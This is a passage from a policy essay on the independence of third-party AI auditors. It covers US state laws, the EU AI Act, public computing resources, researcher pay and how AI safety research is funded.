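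| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Yes, every six months for very large developers | The Commerce Department would license IVOs |

In California and Illinois, the company under review may pay the reviewer. Both states forbid fees that depend on the result, which stops the crudest form of influence. But Gujarat's auditors knew what their clients wanted without contracts that tied their fees to the result.

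California's SB 813 gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The law allows payment "at reasonable market rates" and requires IVOs to manage their conflicts of interest, stay free of control by the company they assess, and report funding changes that affect their independence. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems, but their employers have an interest in how hard the criteria are to meet.

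The law gives companies a modest reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may consider an audit done to the state's standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. This stronger protection would have encouraged more companies to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Connecticut's pilot similarly lets companies that pass a review use it as supporting evidence in civil cases.

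California's companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more closely. Under its final text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 2029 without registering. The term means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a test that only measures what a model can do probably wouldn't count. Auditors can't review their own work or take on a company if another interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They must explain what they couldn't assess, but they don't have to give the report to anyone except the company.

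The law also restricts moves between auditors and AI companies. An auditor can't assign someone to a review if that person worked on its subject in a material role as the company's employee during the previous 12 months. Reviewers can't seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months after finishing, but the final text has no waiting period. Accountants who follow their own profession's rules count as meeting these standards.

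In August 2025, the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost it between $5 million and $10 million a year. Auditors' registration fees will go into an AI Auditors Registration Fund, which will pay for administering the final version but not for any audits.

Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the maximum fine for a first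 violation is only about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed seven weeks before the governor signed the law, sets out how the audit would work. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, though the company may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must name the staff involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

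Under these terms, the auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed its own published safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. The audit would also cover the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the auditor some room to question the framework's claims. The company may redact trade secrets and security information, even from the report the state can request. A regulator would find it hard to tell a careful auditor from a lenient one without seeing the full evidence or ordering a second review.

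According to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations for the pilot, and a policy institute must evaluate it and make recommendations. That evaluation could be more useful than the pilot's small size suggests, particularly if it compares ways of choosing and paying reviewers. In Congress, the Great American AI Act would override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would help protect reviewers from companies that want to sue over a harsh report, but it would also make it harder for people harmed by a careless review to sue.

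The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that could pose systemic risks, as Charnock and colleagues note. Companies find their own evaluators, and the code allows exceptions, for instance when a company searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. A shortage of independent experts therefore weakens the rule.

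Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI providers and publicly declare their interests. The panel can warn the EU's AI Office about a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint panel members or other independent experts to evaluate one. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the laws in force, the AI Act comes closest to separating reviewers from the companies they review, but the panel will find it harder to recruit if companies keep hiring the experts it needs.

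Companies and reviewers will also disagree about what evidence a review needs. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, lets a company that objects to a data request suggest other data that would serve the same purpose. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar procedure for AI, with an arbitrator whose decision binds both sides. Otherwise a company could let a dispute continue until the review was too late to matter.

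### Paying for expertise outside the companies

Rules about reviewers achieve little if nobody outside the companies can do the work. One remedy is publicly funded computing power. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African projects that evaluated AI between 2022 and 2025. Teams that designed their own tests but depended on others for computing power, funding or access to models never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the researchers classified the projects from public documents, but the finding makes sense because a team needs to be able to rerun its test to defend the result.

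Britain has built public supercomputers for AI research, including Isambard-AI in Bristol. The United States began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in 2024. Nvidia offered the pilot $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits. Public computers let academics examine open models without asking a company for permission, but they don't give access to closed models or a company's internal records. A public scheme that relies on donated credits can also lose them if the donors' priorities change.

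Better pay would keep some experts outside AI companies, but raising it for everyone would be expensive. In the payroll data up to 2021, the average gap between industry and academic pay was $65,000 a year for men. At that rate, matching industry pay for all 12,000 academic AI researchers would cost about $780 million a year, while paying the same supplement to 200 people in dedicated reviewing posts would cost $13 million. That supplement would not match companies' offers to the most famous researchers. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, far above ordinary civil service pay. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the authority overseeing IVOs might sit outside government, partly to avoid public salary caps.

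Governments can also borrow experts from universities. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a professor can work for a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension to four, then return to her university. The agency and the university agree on how to share her salary. She gains experience reviewing AI without taking money from an AI company, though she may still hope to work for one later.

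When a professor takes leave to join an AI company, her university could require a fixed end date, a public statement of who pays her, and the use of her company title whenever she speaks about AI policy. When she returns, it could require her to sell or declare any shares and stay out of reviews of her former employer for a year. The university could also refuse to hold her post open if the company's contract would stop her from teaching or publishing what she learned, apart from genuine secrets. No study seems to have tested such rules on AI researchers. If the rules were too strict, some professors would resign, and the university would lose whatever they might have brought back.

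### Who funds independent safety research

Grants can support people who work for neither a university nor a government, but much of the money for AI safety comes from people who have invested in AI companies. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in December 2024 that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, joining its $124 million funding round in 2021 alongside two other major donors to safety research, Jaan Tallinn, who led the round, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

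Todd's figure is an estimate for one year, and it doesn't mean that half of all safety research depends on Anthropic's share price. Moskovitz made his fortune elsewhere, and a donor who plans to give away the profits from his shares has less reason to protect their value. All three men supported work on AI risk before they invested in Anthropic, so their grants may reflect beliefs that also led them to invest. Those beliefs can still shape the field, because donors who think a careful company should build powerful AI may be more willing to fund research on how to build it safely than research on whether to build it at all.

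The companies have given less, as far as public announcements show. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. OpenAI announced a separate $10 million in grants the same year. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project began in 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, public bodies and charities. A government institute leads it, so it works a little like a pooled fund, but the companies' contributions are voluntary and they can decline to renew them.

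METR's ban on donations from employees of leading AI companies will matter more if those employees grow rich and start giving to safety research, but it doesn't cover other donors who privately own shares in AI companies. Most small organisations can't afford to be so selective. If funders published their holdings in AI companies, researchers could at least see the conflicts of interest. Grants lasting several years would leave researchers with less to lose by publishing something unwelcome. Public money would widen the choice of funders, provided the government didn't favour particular AI companies.
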